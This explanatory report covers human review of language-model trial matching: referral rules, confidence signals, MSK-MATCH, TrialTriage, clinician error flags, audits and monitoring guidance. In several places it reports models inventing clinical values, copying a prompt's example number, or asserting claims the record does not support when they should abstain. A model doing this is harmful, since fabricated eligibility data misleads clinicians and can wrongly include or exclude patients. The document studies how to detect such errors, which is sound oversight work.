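Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides alone, and the error rate is the share of those decisions that are wrong. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) gives formulas for both and calls one minus the error rate "selective accuracy".

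If the system refers its most doubtful cases first, higher coverage means more unseen errors. Take an invented system that would make 100 errors if it decided all 1,000 cases alone:

| Coverage | Cases referred | Unseen errors | Error rate among cases decided alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| 80% | 200 | 40 | 5% |
| 60% | 400 | 15 | 2.5% |
| 40% | 600 | 6 | 1.5% |

The first 200 referrals catch 60 errors, but going from 400 to 600 catches only nine more. Where to stop depends on what errors and reviews cost. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of weighing these costs to a 1970 paper by Chow. In its simplest form, the rule is to refer a case when

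p × cost of an error > cost of a review

where p is the probability that the system's own decision is wrong. If a review costs $10 and an unseen error $100, a hospital should refer every case with p above 10%. Going from 400 to 600 referrals would then cost $2,000 and prevent only $900 worth of errors. If an unseen error costs $500, the same 200 reviews prevent $4,500 worth and are worth doing.

False rejections usually go unnoticed, so it makes sense for the system to send a doubtful rejection to a person at a lower probability of error than it would require for a doubtful match.

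The rule also assumes that reviewers are always right. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, evaluates human review as part of the system. If reviewers get a fraction q of the referred cases wrong, p in the rule becomes p − q. With a $10 review and a $100 error, a case with a 12% chance of error would no longer be worth referring if reviewers got 5% of such cases wrong.

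Referrals add up across criteria, as errors do. If a trial has 20 criteria and each has an independent 5% chance of triggering a referral, the system handles only about 36% of patients without a referral. It can reduce reviewers' work by referring just the doubtful criterion, and only if no other criterion has already ruled the patient out.

### What can trigger a referral?

Nobody knows the true value of p for a particular case, so a system has to rely on signals that tend to accompany errors.

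#### A "not enough information" label

The simplest trigger is model output that marks information as missing. Mrs. Lind has no ejection fraction on record, so this trigger works if the model marks the value as missing, but not if it makes up a value of 60% and outputs "met". *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) points out that a wrong but definite label gives no signal that a physician should look at it.

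How often a model abstains depends partly on the labels available. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested models on multiple-choice medical questions and found that even very accurate ones often failed to abstain when uncertain. Adding an explicit option to abstain helped far more than using a larger model or a more advanced prompt. This supports including a "not enough information" label, as TrialGPT does.

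Models also use such an option very differently. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) showed three models 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the evidence on each of 50 synthetic patients, for a total of 200 cases. In every case, a model could give a diagnosis, request one more fact or defer to a clinician. The three models did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 cases. When given all the evidence, Qwen 3.8 27B still requested more in half of the cases, while Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92%. A hospital that switches models may therefore see its number of referrals change sharply even if it changes no other settings.

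Trial matching also benefits from distinguishing between asking for missing information and deferring to an expert's judgment. Mrs. Lind needs a scan to supply her missing ejection fraction, whereas a criterion about "significant" heart disease may require a cardiologist's opinion. If the system labels both cases "not enough information", they go into the same queue, and someone has to work out what each one needs.

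More information doesn't guarantee a better decision. In 105 cases where Qwen requested a fact, it then made a diagnosis 68% of the time when it received that fact and 57% of the time when it received a random one. Yang and Wu consider this difference inconclusive, and the effect on whether the diagnosis was correct was even less clear.

#### Stated confidence

A system can ask the model how sure it is and refer the cases with low scores to a person. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) compared this with other ways of choosing which cases to refer. GPT-5-mini read the treatment histories of 136 people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and decided at each change of treatment whether a new line of therapy had begun. Cancer trials often limit how many lines a patient may have had, so the task is close to trial matching.

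The researchers already had clinicians' answers for all 136 patients, so they could simulate the review. They counted how many patients someone had to review before only 5% of all patients still had an unreviewed error. The last column follows from their figures:

| How the simulation chose patients for review | Patients reviewed | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% | About 28% |
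| Lowest confidence stated by the model | 62.2% | About 13% |
| Lowest confidence based on clinicians' earlier decisions | 44.6% | About 9% |
| Perfect knowledge of which patients had errors | 29.8% | About 7% |

Stated confidence was clearly better than chance at identifying errors, but it missed many of them. A model's stated confidence may be just as high when it has misread a record as when it has read it correctly. The last column also shows how much the denominator matters, since an error rate of 5% among all patients can mean 9% among those the system decided alone.

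The better method is to group similar decisions, such as those on whether a stem-cell transplant starts a new line of therapy, and count how often clinicians have overturned the model's answers in that group, rather than use the model's ratings of its own answers. The estimated probability of error is (e + 4π) / (n + 4), where n is the number of answers that clinicians have checked, e is the number they overturned, and π is a starting estimate based on how consistently clinicians decide that kind of case. If they overturned six of 20 answers and π is 0.2, the estimate is 6.8/24, or 28%.

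This works because the model's errors were concentrated in certain types of treatment change. Switches to a different class of drug made up 62.6% of the changes but 5.4% of the errors, while changes involving a transplant made up 8.7% of the changes and 34% of the errors. A trial-matching system could likewise send a person the types of criteria it often gets wrong, such as a heart attack within the past six months. It would need checked answers, some of which could come from errors that clinicians flag.

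Oni and colleagues work at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, and their result comes from one small cohort and one inexpensive model. A stronger model's stated confidence may be more accurate. In TrialGPT 2.0, Fang and colleagues show a confidence estimate for each trial, which a reviewer can use as a warning but which does not determine whether a case gets reviewed.

#### Disagreement between runs or models

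A system can also label each criterion twice and refer those on which the labels differ. How well this works depends on how many errors the two runs share. Suppose two models each mislabel 10 of 100 yes-or-no criteria:

| Shared errors | Criteria referred | Decided alone | Error rate among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (what chance would produce) | 18 | 82 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 10 | 90 | 5.6% |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 10% |

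Running the same model twice is likely to give a result near the bottom of the table, because a model that mistakes a measurement from 2021 for a current one will often do so again. Repeated runs mainly catch cases where the model was almost as likely to choose a different label. Two different models should share fewer errors, but if both receive the same passages from the search step, neither can find a scan result that the search missed.

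Referring cases when models disagree can also produce too many referrals. In the test by Yang and Wu, any two of the three models chose different actions in 34% to 62% of cases. Referring all of these would leave people with much of the work, although many of the disagreements were about whether to ask for more facts rather than about the diagnosis.

#### A failed evidence check

If the model has to quote the record for each label, software can send a person every label whose quotation does not appear in the record. This catches invented quotations but misses most wrong labels, as it did in the test by Windisch and colleagues.

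#### Fixed rules applied to extracted facts

The model can instead extract facts from the record and leave the decision to an ordinary program. For Mrs. Lind's trial, the program could require a number for the ejection fraction and a date within the past three months, and send her case to a person if either is missing. It could do the same for patients with two conflicting values or a value close to the threshold.

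Such rules catch missing values, old dates and faulty comparisons every time if the model has extracted the facts correctly, but they can't catch an invented value with a plausible date. If the model extracts "60%, last month" from a record that contains no scan, the program will mark the patient as meeting the criterion.

### MSK-MATCH: 61.9% of cases without review

MSK-MATCH, the Memorial Sloan Kettering system, is the most relevant published example of automatic referral in trial matching. In 2025, Rosenthal and colleagues tested it on 88,518 documents from 731 patients across six breast cancer trials. It resolved 61.9% of cases automatically and referred 38.1% to a person. The workflow, including human review, had an accuracy of 98.6%, a sensitivity of 98.4% and a specificity of 98.7%.

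The 98.6% combines the cases that the system decided alone with those that a person reviewed, so it doesn't show how often the unreviewed decisions were wrong. Out of 1,000 cases, the system would decide 619 alone, people would review 381, and 14 would end up wrong. Those 14 errors could lie anywhere:

| Errors among the 381 reviewed cases | Errors among the 619 unreviewed cases | Error rate without review |
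|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 2.3% |
| 7 | 7 | 1.1% |
| 14 | 0 | 0% |

If the two percentages refer to the same cases, the error rate among the unreviewed cases was therefore at most about 2.3%. It was that high if reviewers decided every referred case correctly.

The abstract refers to "cases", "patient-level" eligibility and "patient-trial" pairs without saying how these relate, so its figures may not all count the same thing. A case can't simply be one of the 731 patients, because no whole number of patients gives the reported percentage (452 would be 61.8% and 453 would be 62.0%). Cases are probably patient-trial pairs, since the study covered six trials. If the accuracy figure counts patients instead of pairs, the 2.3% is only a rough guide.

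#### What the time saving depends on

For referred cases, reviewers saw a form that the system had already filled in with its answers and explanations. This cut the time per case from 20 minutes to 43 seconds. The average cost was $0.96 per patient-trial pair.

If every case takes 20 minutes by hand, 1,000 cases take about 333 hours. Referring only 381 of them to a person cuts this to 127 hours, and the prefilled forms cut it further to less than five. Referral therefore saves more hours than the forms do.

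In 43 seconds, a reviewer can check one or two quoted passages but can't search a long record. The referred cases are presumably the doubtful ones, and a prefilled answer may lead her to accept a mistake she would have avoided with a blank form. The workflow's high accuracy suggests this rarely happened. It would still help to know how accurate reviewers were on the referred cases alone, with and without the prefilled answers.

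#### Auditing the unreviewed cases

A hospital can measure the error rate among unreviewed cases by sending a random sample of them to a person who does not see the system's answer. This also catches errors that no trigger would have flagged. The sample has to be fairly large. If 2.3% of the 619 unreviewed decisions are wrong, checking 31 of them (5%) gives only about an even chance of finding any error, while checking 130 gives about a 95% chance.

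#### The planned prospective trial

Memorial Sloan Kettering planned to start a prospective trial of MSK-MATCH in January 2026, covering 2,500 new patient visits in breast radiation oncology. Doctors alternate each month between the AI-assisted workflow and usual care. In the AI months, the system screens all upcoming new patients, a coordinator checks the cases it refers, and each doctor receives a summary before the weekly clinic.

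The main outcome is the share of visits that lead to a patient joining a breast radiation trial within 60 days. With 2,500 visits, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.57 percentage points. The researchers also planned to count the patient-trial pairs screened, calculate the cost of each and interview staff. These outcomes can show whether the workflow helps recruitment, but not how many eligible patients it rejected without review.

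### TrialTriage: asking the investigator

Referring a case to a person often just puts it in a queue. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* cites earlier studies in which 20% to 25% of prescreened patients needed manual review because their data were incomplete or ambiguous. A patient can lose her place in a trial while she waits. In another study it cites, 20% of patients whose scans showed that their cancer had progressed started another treatment before anyone heard about a trial, because processing was delayed by 48 hours.

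Kenneth Kern's TrialTriage tries to resolve these cases by email. It works in five steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the patient's description and extracts seven facts: the diagnosis, age, ECOG status and four blood test results.
2. A fixed program compares them with the trial's requirements and classifies the patient as eligible, not eligible or ambiguous.
3. If the patient is ambiguous, the system emails the trial's investigator to ask for the missing or unclear fact.
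4. Claude checks whether the reply contains usable information. If it does, Claude extracts the new fact and the program classifies the patient again.
5. If nobody replies within 24 hours, the system sends a second email. After another 24 hours, it hands the case over for manual review.

The investigator remains responsible for every final decision. For Mrs. Lind, an equivalent system could request the ejection fraction from her oncologist and reclassify her as soon as a result arrived.

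#### 90 cases without an error

Kern tested the system on 90 synthetic patients with pancreatic cancer, and it classified all of them correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 96% to 100%, but that only accounts for the number of cases, not for the test being much easier than real prescreening.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4 each wrote 30 of the cases, in two or three sentences apiece, from instructions based on the same seven criteria that the program applies. A third of the cases were ambiguous by design, so the two-thirds coverage doesn't show how many real patients the system could classify alone. Real early-phase cancer trials often have more than 60 criteria.

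The perfect score also came after a correction. At first, TrialTriage's results differed from the answer key on more than half of Grok's cases, because the program recognised "pancreatic adenocarcinoma" but not "pancreatic cancer". Kern added the second term and ran the final evaluation with the corrected program. The repair was sensible, but it meant the 90 cases were no longer a fresh test. In a hospital, the same kind of gap could cause the program to reject or refer large numbers of patients until somebody noticed it.

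He tried the email exchange on only six cases and played the investigator himself. In four replies he supplied the missing data, and the system reclassified all four patients as eligible. In the other two he wrote that he did not have the information, and the system correctly left both patients as ambiguous. These tests show that the mechanism works, but not whether busy investigators would answer accurately and within 48 hours.

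Five experienced reviewers also classified the 30 cases written by Claude, with an average accuracy of 96.7%. Two of them accepted an 83-year-old although the upper age limit was 80, a mistake that a program given the patient's correct age will not make.

Kern paid for the work himself and declared no conflicts of interest, according to the journal version of *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity*. That version also lists his affiliation with an oncology advisory company.

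### Should fixed rules make the decision?

Like other systems of its kind, TrialTriage uses a language model to extract the facts and fixed rules to make the decision. The argument for this design is that language models read free text well but apply strict logic unreliably. Rules give the same answer for the same facts, and a reviewer can see which fact and which threshold produced it. They also make referral more predictable, because a missing fact leads to a referral regardless of the model's confidence.

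CancerNetwork's *Closing the Trial Access Gap* (2026) makes this case on the basis of a 12-month study by Arturo Loaiza-Bonilla and colleagues, which covered 3,804 patients with advanced cancer. In their system, language models extract facts and translate them into standard medical terms. A knowledge graph, a structured database of oncology concepts and their relationships, then applies the eligibility logic. About 25% of cases go to a person. The study compared F1 scores:

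| Version | F1 score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a plain prompt | 0.47 |
| GPT-4 with a request to reason step by step | 0.67 |
| Full system without the knowledge graph | 0.79 |
| Full system without the division of work among several models | 0.78 |
| Full system | 0.82 |

The full system was far better than GPT-4 alone, but the rules seem to explain little of the difference. Removing the knowledge graph lowered performance by only three points, while the full system beat the better GPT-4 version by 15. Most of that advantage must have come from something else, such as better extraction or models adapted to oncology. GPT-4 is also an old model, so the comparison does not show how much a current one would gain from fixed rules.

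According to the published counts, the system screened 23,912 patient-trial pairs, and oncologists confirmed 17,912 matches. If the F1 scores were calculated on those pairs, a program that always answered "match" would have scored at least 0.86, higher than the full system. The scores probably come from a different set of pairs, so it is hard to judge what 0.82 would mean in practice.

Many of the remaining errors arose before the rules could help. Of all the remaining errors, 32% came from reasoning about time, 28% from missing structured data, 18% from ambiguous or negated wording, 12% from faulty text recognition in scanned documents, and 10% from mismatches between medical terms, the same kind of problem that TrialTriage had with "pancreatic cancer". Better rules might reduce the errors about time, but only if the record contains the right dates and the model extracts them.

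Rules also need upkeep. According to CancerNetwork, maintaining the knowledge graph takes about 20 hours a month for a curator and four for an oncologist. That is a modest amount of work for a large network, but a small hospital would probably have to buy the service from a company.

*SatIR* (2026) describes a system that searches for trials by turning criteria into logical constraints, but uses a language model and the original text for the final match. Its developers found nuanced clinical judgements and loosely defined patient groups too hard to formalise completely. A mixed design seems more realistic than relying only on rules or only on a language model. Rules would handle ages, dates and laboratory values, and a language model would handle criteria that call for judgement, with a low threshold for referring cases to a person.

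The strongest advocates of fixed rules also sell them. Massive Bio, which promotes systems built on knowledge graphs as the missing infrastructure of oncology, lists Loaiza-Bonilla as its co-founder and Chief Medical AI Officer, and *Transforming oncology clinical trial matching through multi-agent AI* discloses Loaiza-Bonilla's leadership role and stock in the company. This doesn't make the results wrong, but an independent group could test the approach more convincingly by giving one current model the same patients twice, once to decide alone and once only to extract the facts for a set of rules. Both versions would have to refer the same share of cases to a person, since a system can lower its error rate by deciding fewer cases.

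## How could clinicians' error reports correct the system?

Automatic referral sends doubtful cases to a person before anyone acts on them. Clinicians' error reports come later, when a reviewer notices a wrong label or explanation. After their experts found nine confabulations in TrialMatchAI's output, Abdallah and colleagues called for future systems to let clinicians review recommendations and report misclassifications, so that developers could keep improving the system. They did not build or test a reporting feature.

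Hardly anyone else has tested a feedback loop for trial matching. Qian describes recruitment as a loop in which reviewers' corrections lead to better prompts and search settings, but the paper is conceptual and has no data. Regenstrief Institute's *Collaborative Impact* describes a live study of AI screening at two satellite sites of the hospital group IU Health. Feedback from patients, clinicians and staff guides changes to the tool, but the study has no final outcomes yet.

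*TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* cites a study in which human feedback raised accuracy from 88.0% to 92.7%. Those figures match Ferber and colleagues' test of GPT-4o, where the score rose because the researchers revised the reference labels, so the increase isn't evidence that feedback improved the model.

### What a flag should record

Engineers can do little with a thumbs-down, because they need enough detail to reproduce the error. Suppose the system labels Mrs. Lind's heart criterion "met" and reports an ejection fraction of 60%, although nobody has measured it. A coordinator looks for the scan, can't find it and files this flag:

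| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Inclusion 3: ejection fraction of at least 50% |
| Label | Met |
| Explanation | "Her echocardiogram showed an ejection fraction of 60%" |
| Source passages | The three passages that the search returned |
| Reason | Value not in the record; should be "not enough information" |
| Version | Model, prompt, search settings and trial criteria in use that day |

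The software can fill in every row of the error report except the reason, which the coordinator could choose from a short list. That list needs separate entries for a wrong label and an unsupported explanation. Abdallah and colleagues' proposal mentions only misclassifications, so a form that followed it literally would give the coordinator no way to report an invented ejection fraction when the label was correct.

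The version matters because the parts of a system change at different times. In the tumour board test of TrialGPT 2.0, Fang and colleagues refreshed the list of trials every week and recorded the model, prompt and search settings. Without such a record, an engineer who reruns Mrs. Lind's case months later may get the right answer and not know whether anyone has fixed the fault.

### From the flag to a repair

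A second person should first check that the flag is right. Qian suggests that a clinician or qualified trial reviewer decide ambiguous cases, and that a lead reviewer or a panel decide cases where the model's answer differs from a human reader's, with a written record each time. For Mrs. Lind, another coordinator can confirm that the record contains no scan result. A cardiologist or the trial's investigator would need to check a flag about "significant" heart disease.

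An engineer then follows the error from the record to the label:

| What the engineer finds | What probably needs repair |
|---|---|
| The fact is in the record, but the search did not return it | Search |
| The model received the right passage and misread it | Prompt or model |
| The explanation is right, but the label doesn't follow from it | Prompt, or a fixed rule that sets the label |
| Staff and system understand the criterion differently | Wording of the criterion |
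| Nothing in the record supports the explanation | Prompt or model |

In this example, none of the three passages contains an ejection fraction, but the prompt illustrates the criterion with "LVEF 60%: met", and the model has apparently copied that number into Mrs. Lind's explanation. The engineer deletes the illustration and tells the model to quote a source and a date for every measurement. Staff also look for other patients whom the system matched on an ejection fraction of 60%, since the same fault may have affected them.

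Some faults can't be fixed quickly. Qian suggests that a hospital could respond to incidents by adding a checkpoint or automating less. For instance, if the model kept inventing heart measurements, a person could check that criterion for every patient.

### Rerunning past cases

A new prompt can fix Mrs. Lind's case and break others. Before releasing it, the hospital should run the old and new versions on a fixed set of past cases with settled labels. Suppose the set contains 100 patients with an ejection fraction on record and 100 without:

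| Error | Old prompt | New prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a value that isn't there | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Misses a value that is there | 4 | 12 | 5 |
| Total | 11 | 13 | 6 |

The new prompt prevents most fabrications, but the model now ignores values in tables because it can't find a sentence to quote. Total errors rise from 11 to 13, an increase that retesting only Mrs. Lind's case would have missed. Once the engineer lets a table row count as a quotation, the total falls to 6.

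Because these 200 patients were used to make the repair, testing it on patients the engineer has not seen would be fairer. Fang and colleagues followed the same principle when they used clinicians' feedback to refine the rules for ranking trials at each site. They never tested a rule on a case whose feedback had helped refine it.

They also recommend treating any substantive change to the model, prompt, search, trial list or ranking rules as a new version, which each site should retest before clinical use. Trial lists can change weekly, so this is practical only if most of the retesting is automatic.

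Stanford Medicine has the closest published example of such a routine. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, which lets language models read the hospital's patient records. For each fixed task, such as deciding whether a patient could transfer to another unit, the team keeps a test set with labels from clinicians. It reruns the set whenever a supplier updates or withdraws the model, and adds clinicians' verdicts from daily use. It also periodically re-extracts some of the same records and compares them with the originals, which can reveal a broken data feed that might otherwise look like a model error.

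ChatEHR's fixed tasks resemble trial matching, but its published results show how often clinicians agreed with the output, not how much their corrections improved it.

### Weekly reviews of three cancer trials

The most direct evidence on trial matching comes from a project at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas, which Giuliani Schmitt, Taing and colleagues presented at a meeting of the American Society for Radiation Oncology as *Enhancing Oncology Trial Recruitment with AI*. From November 2024 to February 2025, they used GPT-4o and a search of patients' records to screen for three trials. The system judged five or six key criteria per trial and ranked the patients for research staff. A physician then determined whether each ranked patient was actually eligible.

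During the first month, the team met weekly to go through the false positives and false negatives. They revised the prompts and the way the system interpreted the eligibility rules. As an example of the effect on complex criteria, they report that sensitivity rose from 75% to 86% and specificity from 85% to 100% within a month. The results for the whole project were:

| Trial | Criteria | Patients per criterion (median) | Sensitivity (median) | Specificity (median) |
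|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head and neck cancer | 5 | 27.5 | 98.2% | 69.8% |
| Breast cancer | 6 | 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Prostate cancer | 6 | 33 | 100% | 100% |

This is encouraging, but the numbers are small. Six out of eight is 75% and six out of seven is 86%, so a single patient could account for the rise in sensitivity. The team chose this example to illustrate the improvement, and other criteria may have improved less. It is unclear from the abstract whether the two measurements used the same patients, and no comparison group kept the old prompts. On the head and neck trial, the system still passed about three in ten patients who did not meet a typical criterion.

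The project team also had a physician judge every ranked patient instead of relying on voluntary flags. This gave them a fairly complete list of errors to discuss each week. A hospital that waits for busy coordinators to report problems would have a much less complete list.

### How many errors do clinicians report?

For trial-matching systems in routine use, no hospital seems to have published how many flags clinicians raised, what corrections followed or how accuracy changed over time. A similar tool at Stanford, SCM Navigator, gives some idea of what to expect. *Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool* (Wang, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) describes how it uses OpenAI's o3-mini to compare surgical patients' notes and medicines with written criteria and judge whether they need extra care from hospital physicians.

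Between September 2025 and February 2026, the tool sorted 6,193 cases. The physicians could record a yes or a no for each one and give a reason when they turned down a suggestion. They did so for 1,077 cases (17%). By their verdicts, the tool had wrongly selected 203 patients and wrongly rejected 19. (The paper also gives 163 for the first figure, but 203 fits its main sensitivity and specificity results.)

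The published rates make it possible to estimate which cases the physicians judged:

| Tool's verdict | All cases | Cases with a physician's verdict | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 1,582 | About 480 (30%) | 203 |
| Rejected | 4,611 | About 597 (13%) | 19 |

Physicians were more than twice as likely to give a verdict on a selected patient as on a rejected one. They judged that the tool had wrongly rejected 19 of the 597 rejected patients they gave verdicts on. If that error rate held for all 4,611 rejected patients, about 147 would have been wrongly rejected. The true number could be lower if physicians mostly gave verdicts on rejections that looked doubtful.

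Flags probably miss even more false rejections in trial matching, because many coordinators see only recommended trials or patients, whereas Stanford's physicians could see the rejected patients on their list.

Clinicians are unlikely to report a confabulation when the label is correct, because the result looks right. ChatEHR has a chat window in which clinicians can ask about a patient's record and rate the answers, but only about 5% of users give feedback. Shah and colleagues therefore checked 719 summaries from a sample of conversations against the records. On average, each summary contained 0.73 claims that the record did not support and 1.60 that contradicted it. Half of the summaries had at least two such claims.

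Yet when users rated answers that summarised a patient's history, 73% of the ratings were positive. The ratings and the audit cover different samples, but the gap suggests that many users don't notice unsupported claims or don't think them worth reporting. The rate doesn't apply to trial matching, because a summary of a whole record contains many more claims than an explanation of one criterion.

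### Finding the errors that nobody reported

#### Random audits

Random audits of rejected patients show how many errors clinicians don't flag. Suppose a system rejects 5,000 patients in a year and clinicians flag four false rejections. An audit of 300 rejected patients finds three more, or 1% of the sample. This suggests about 50 false rejections in all, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17 to 145, so even the lower end is about four times the number clinicians flagged.

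A smaller random sample of explanations, including those with correct labels, does the same for confabulations.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* recommends monitoring errors by subgroup, especially for patients with incomplete records or conditions that doctors have described in unusual terms. A sample of 300 may include only a handful of these patients, so they may need a separate sample. The paper also warns against using such systems to deny patients a clinician's review without human verification or a way to appeal. Patients can't appeal a rejection they never learn about, so in prescreening the hospital would have to rely mainly on verification and audits.

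#### Double review

Two people who independently check the same sample can estimate how many errors both have missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, with 20 in common. Together they have found 50 different errors. The second reviewer found 20 of the first reviewer's 40, so she seems to catch about half of all errors. If her 30 are half of the total, then:

total errors ≈ 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

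That leaves about ten errors that neither reviewer found. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones are in a second catch.

The estimate assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently, but reviewers often miss the same ones. Suppose the sample also contains 40 invented ejection fractions, so plausible that neither reviewer looks them up. The reviewers' counts don't change, so the formula still gives 60, although the true total is 100. The estimate is therefore better read as a minimum.

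The formula can also overestimate the total if the two searches find different kinds of things, because they then overlap less. At the Illinois tumour board, TrialGPT 2.0 found 45 of the trials that clinicians ultimately recommended and the staff's own search found 17, with eight in common. The formula gives 45 × 17 / 8, or about 96 suitable trials, 42 more than the board recommended. Some of those 42 may exist, but the estimate is too high if the staff and the system tend to look for different kinds of trials.

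### When the correction is wrong

Clinicians also make mistakes when they report errors. Wang and colleagues reviewed the charts of all 19 patients whom SCM Navigator had supposedly rejected by mistake:

| Main cause of the disagreement | Patients |
|---|---|
| Written criteria left out something relevant | 7 |
| Physician misjudged the case | 3 |
| Wrong entry on the feedback form | 3 |
| Complication arose after the tool's decision | 2 |
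| Notes were incomplete | 2 |
| Model misapplied clearly documented criteria | 2 |

They estimate that the tool correctly rejected at least eight of the 19. They also reviewed 15 patients whom physicians had turned down as not complex enough and who never received the extra care. Six of these patients clearly met the written criteria.

A hospital that trained its model on every flag would teach it these mistakes too. Before launch, Wang and colleagues compared physicians' routine decisions on 232 past cases with labels from a careful joint review. The physicians were right in 75% of cases and o3-mini in 96%. The model's score is somewhat inflated because the team refined the prompt on those cases, but routine decisions were clearly a poor standard for correct answers. Unchecked flags in the fixed test set can also make a good repair look like a failure.

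Training a model on clinicians' error reports can make it worse, even when every report is correct. Clinicians mostly report false matches, because those are the errors they see, so the trained model will tend to reject more patients. The number of reports then falls, and the hospital may conclude that the system has improved when it is missing more eligible patients. A test set with enough eligible patients would reveal the drop in sensitivity.

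An unflagged label isn't necessarily correct. Most of SCM Navigator's decisions received no verdict, and automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong label. Training data should therefore come from properly adjudicated cases, including cases from random audits. For many errors, changing a prompt or a search setting is probably safer than retraining the model, because staff can read and reverse the change.

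### Guidance and rules on monitoring

The most specific guidance comes from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which brings together health systems, technology developers and patient advocates. In August 2026, it released a best practice guide and a testing framework for AI-supported trial matching (CHAI, 2026). The working group's leaders came from six organisations, including UT Southwestern and Triomics, the company behind Mount Sinai's PRISM.

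CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* includes these measures for use after launch:

- sensitivity and specificity on live patients
- confirmed eligible patients per 1,000 screened, by site, subgroup or period
- technical failures per hour of operation, from the system's logs
- a review of the ways in which the system fails, such as exclusions based on hallucinations
- regular human scoring of explanations for accuracy, citations and other qualities

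To show why monitoring matters, CHAI cites a meta-analysis of automatic matching in oncology, in which sensitivity was about 90% on past records. In a prospective test of four tools, average sensitivity was only 32%. The tools and patients differed, so live use doesn't explain the whole gap, but a hospital can't assume its system will perform as well as it did in a published test.

Measuring sensitivity requires an audit of rejected patients, but the number of eligible patients per 1,000 is much easier to track. If it falls from 12 to six while the trials stay the same, staff should investigate, although the cause may be a change in the mix of patients rather than in the system. The scoring instrument for explanations was designed for clinical summaries, and CHAI advises hospitals to set their own baseline for it.

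Hospitals should also check the framework's benchmarks against their sources. The framework cites Beattie and colleagues' paper for 97.9% agreement and no false positives, but in that study GPT-4 had an accuracy of 87% and wrongly labelled 30 criteria "met".

The Duke Clinical Research Institute (DCRI, 2026) reports from an expert meeting that people can't feasibly review every AI output at scale. It suggests checking riskier uses more and adding AI agents that detect declining quality and alert staff. It classes tools that inform trial operations as intermediate risk and those that directly affect patient-facing decisions as high risk. A ranked list for a coordinator is probably intermediate risk, while a rejection that nobody reviews is closer to high risk.

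The UK government's *Oversight and monitoring activities*, general clinical trial guidance that wasn't written for AI, describes how a trial's sponsor (the organisation responsible for the trial) usually oversees work it delegates. The sponsor assesses the other party's processes, holds regular review meetings and may carry out audits. A sponsor could reasonably do the same when a site or company uses a language model for prescreening.

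The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI, 2025) defines trial quality as "the absence of errors that matter" and advises trial teams to measure error rates during the trial. For a matching system, this would mean counting invented safety measurements and missed eligible patients separately from harmless mix-ups between "not excluded" and "not applicable".

The EU's AI Act requires monitoring of systems it classes as high-risk. Whether a prescreening tool is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, for example whether it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.
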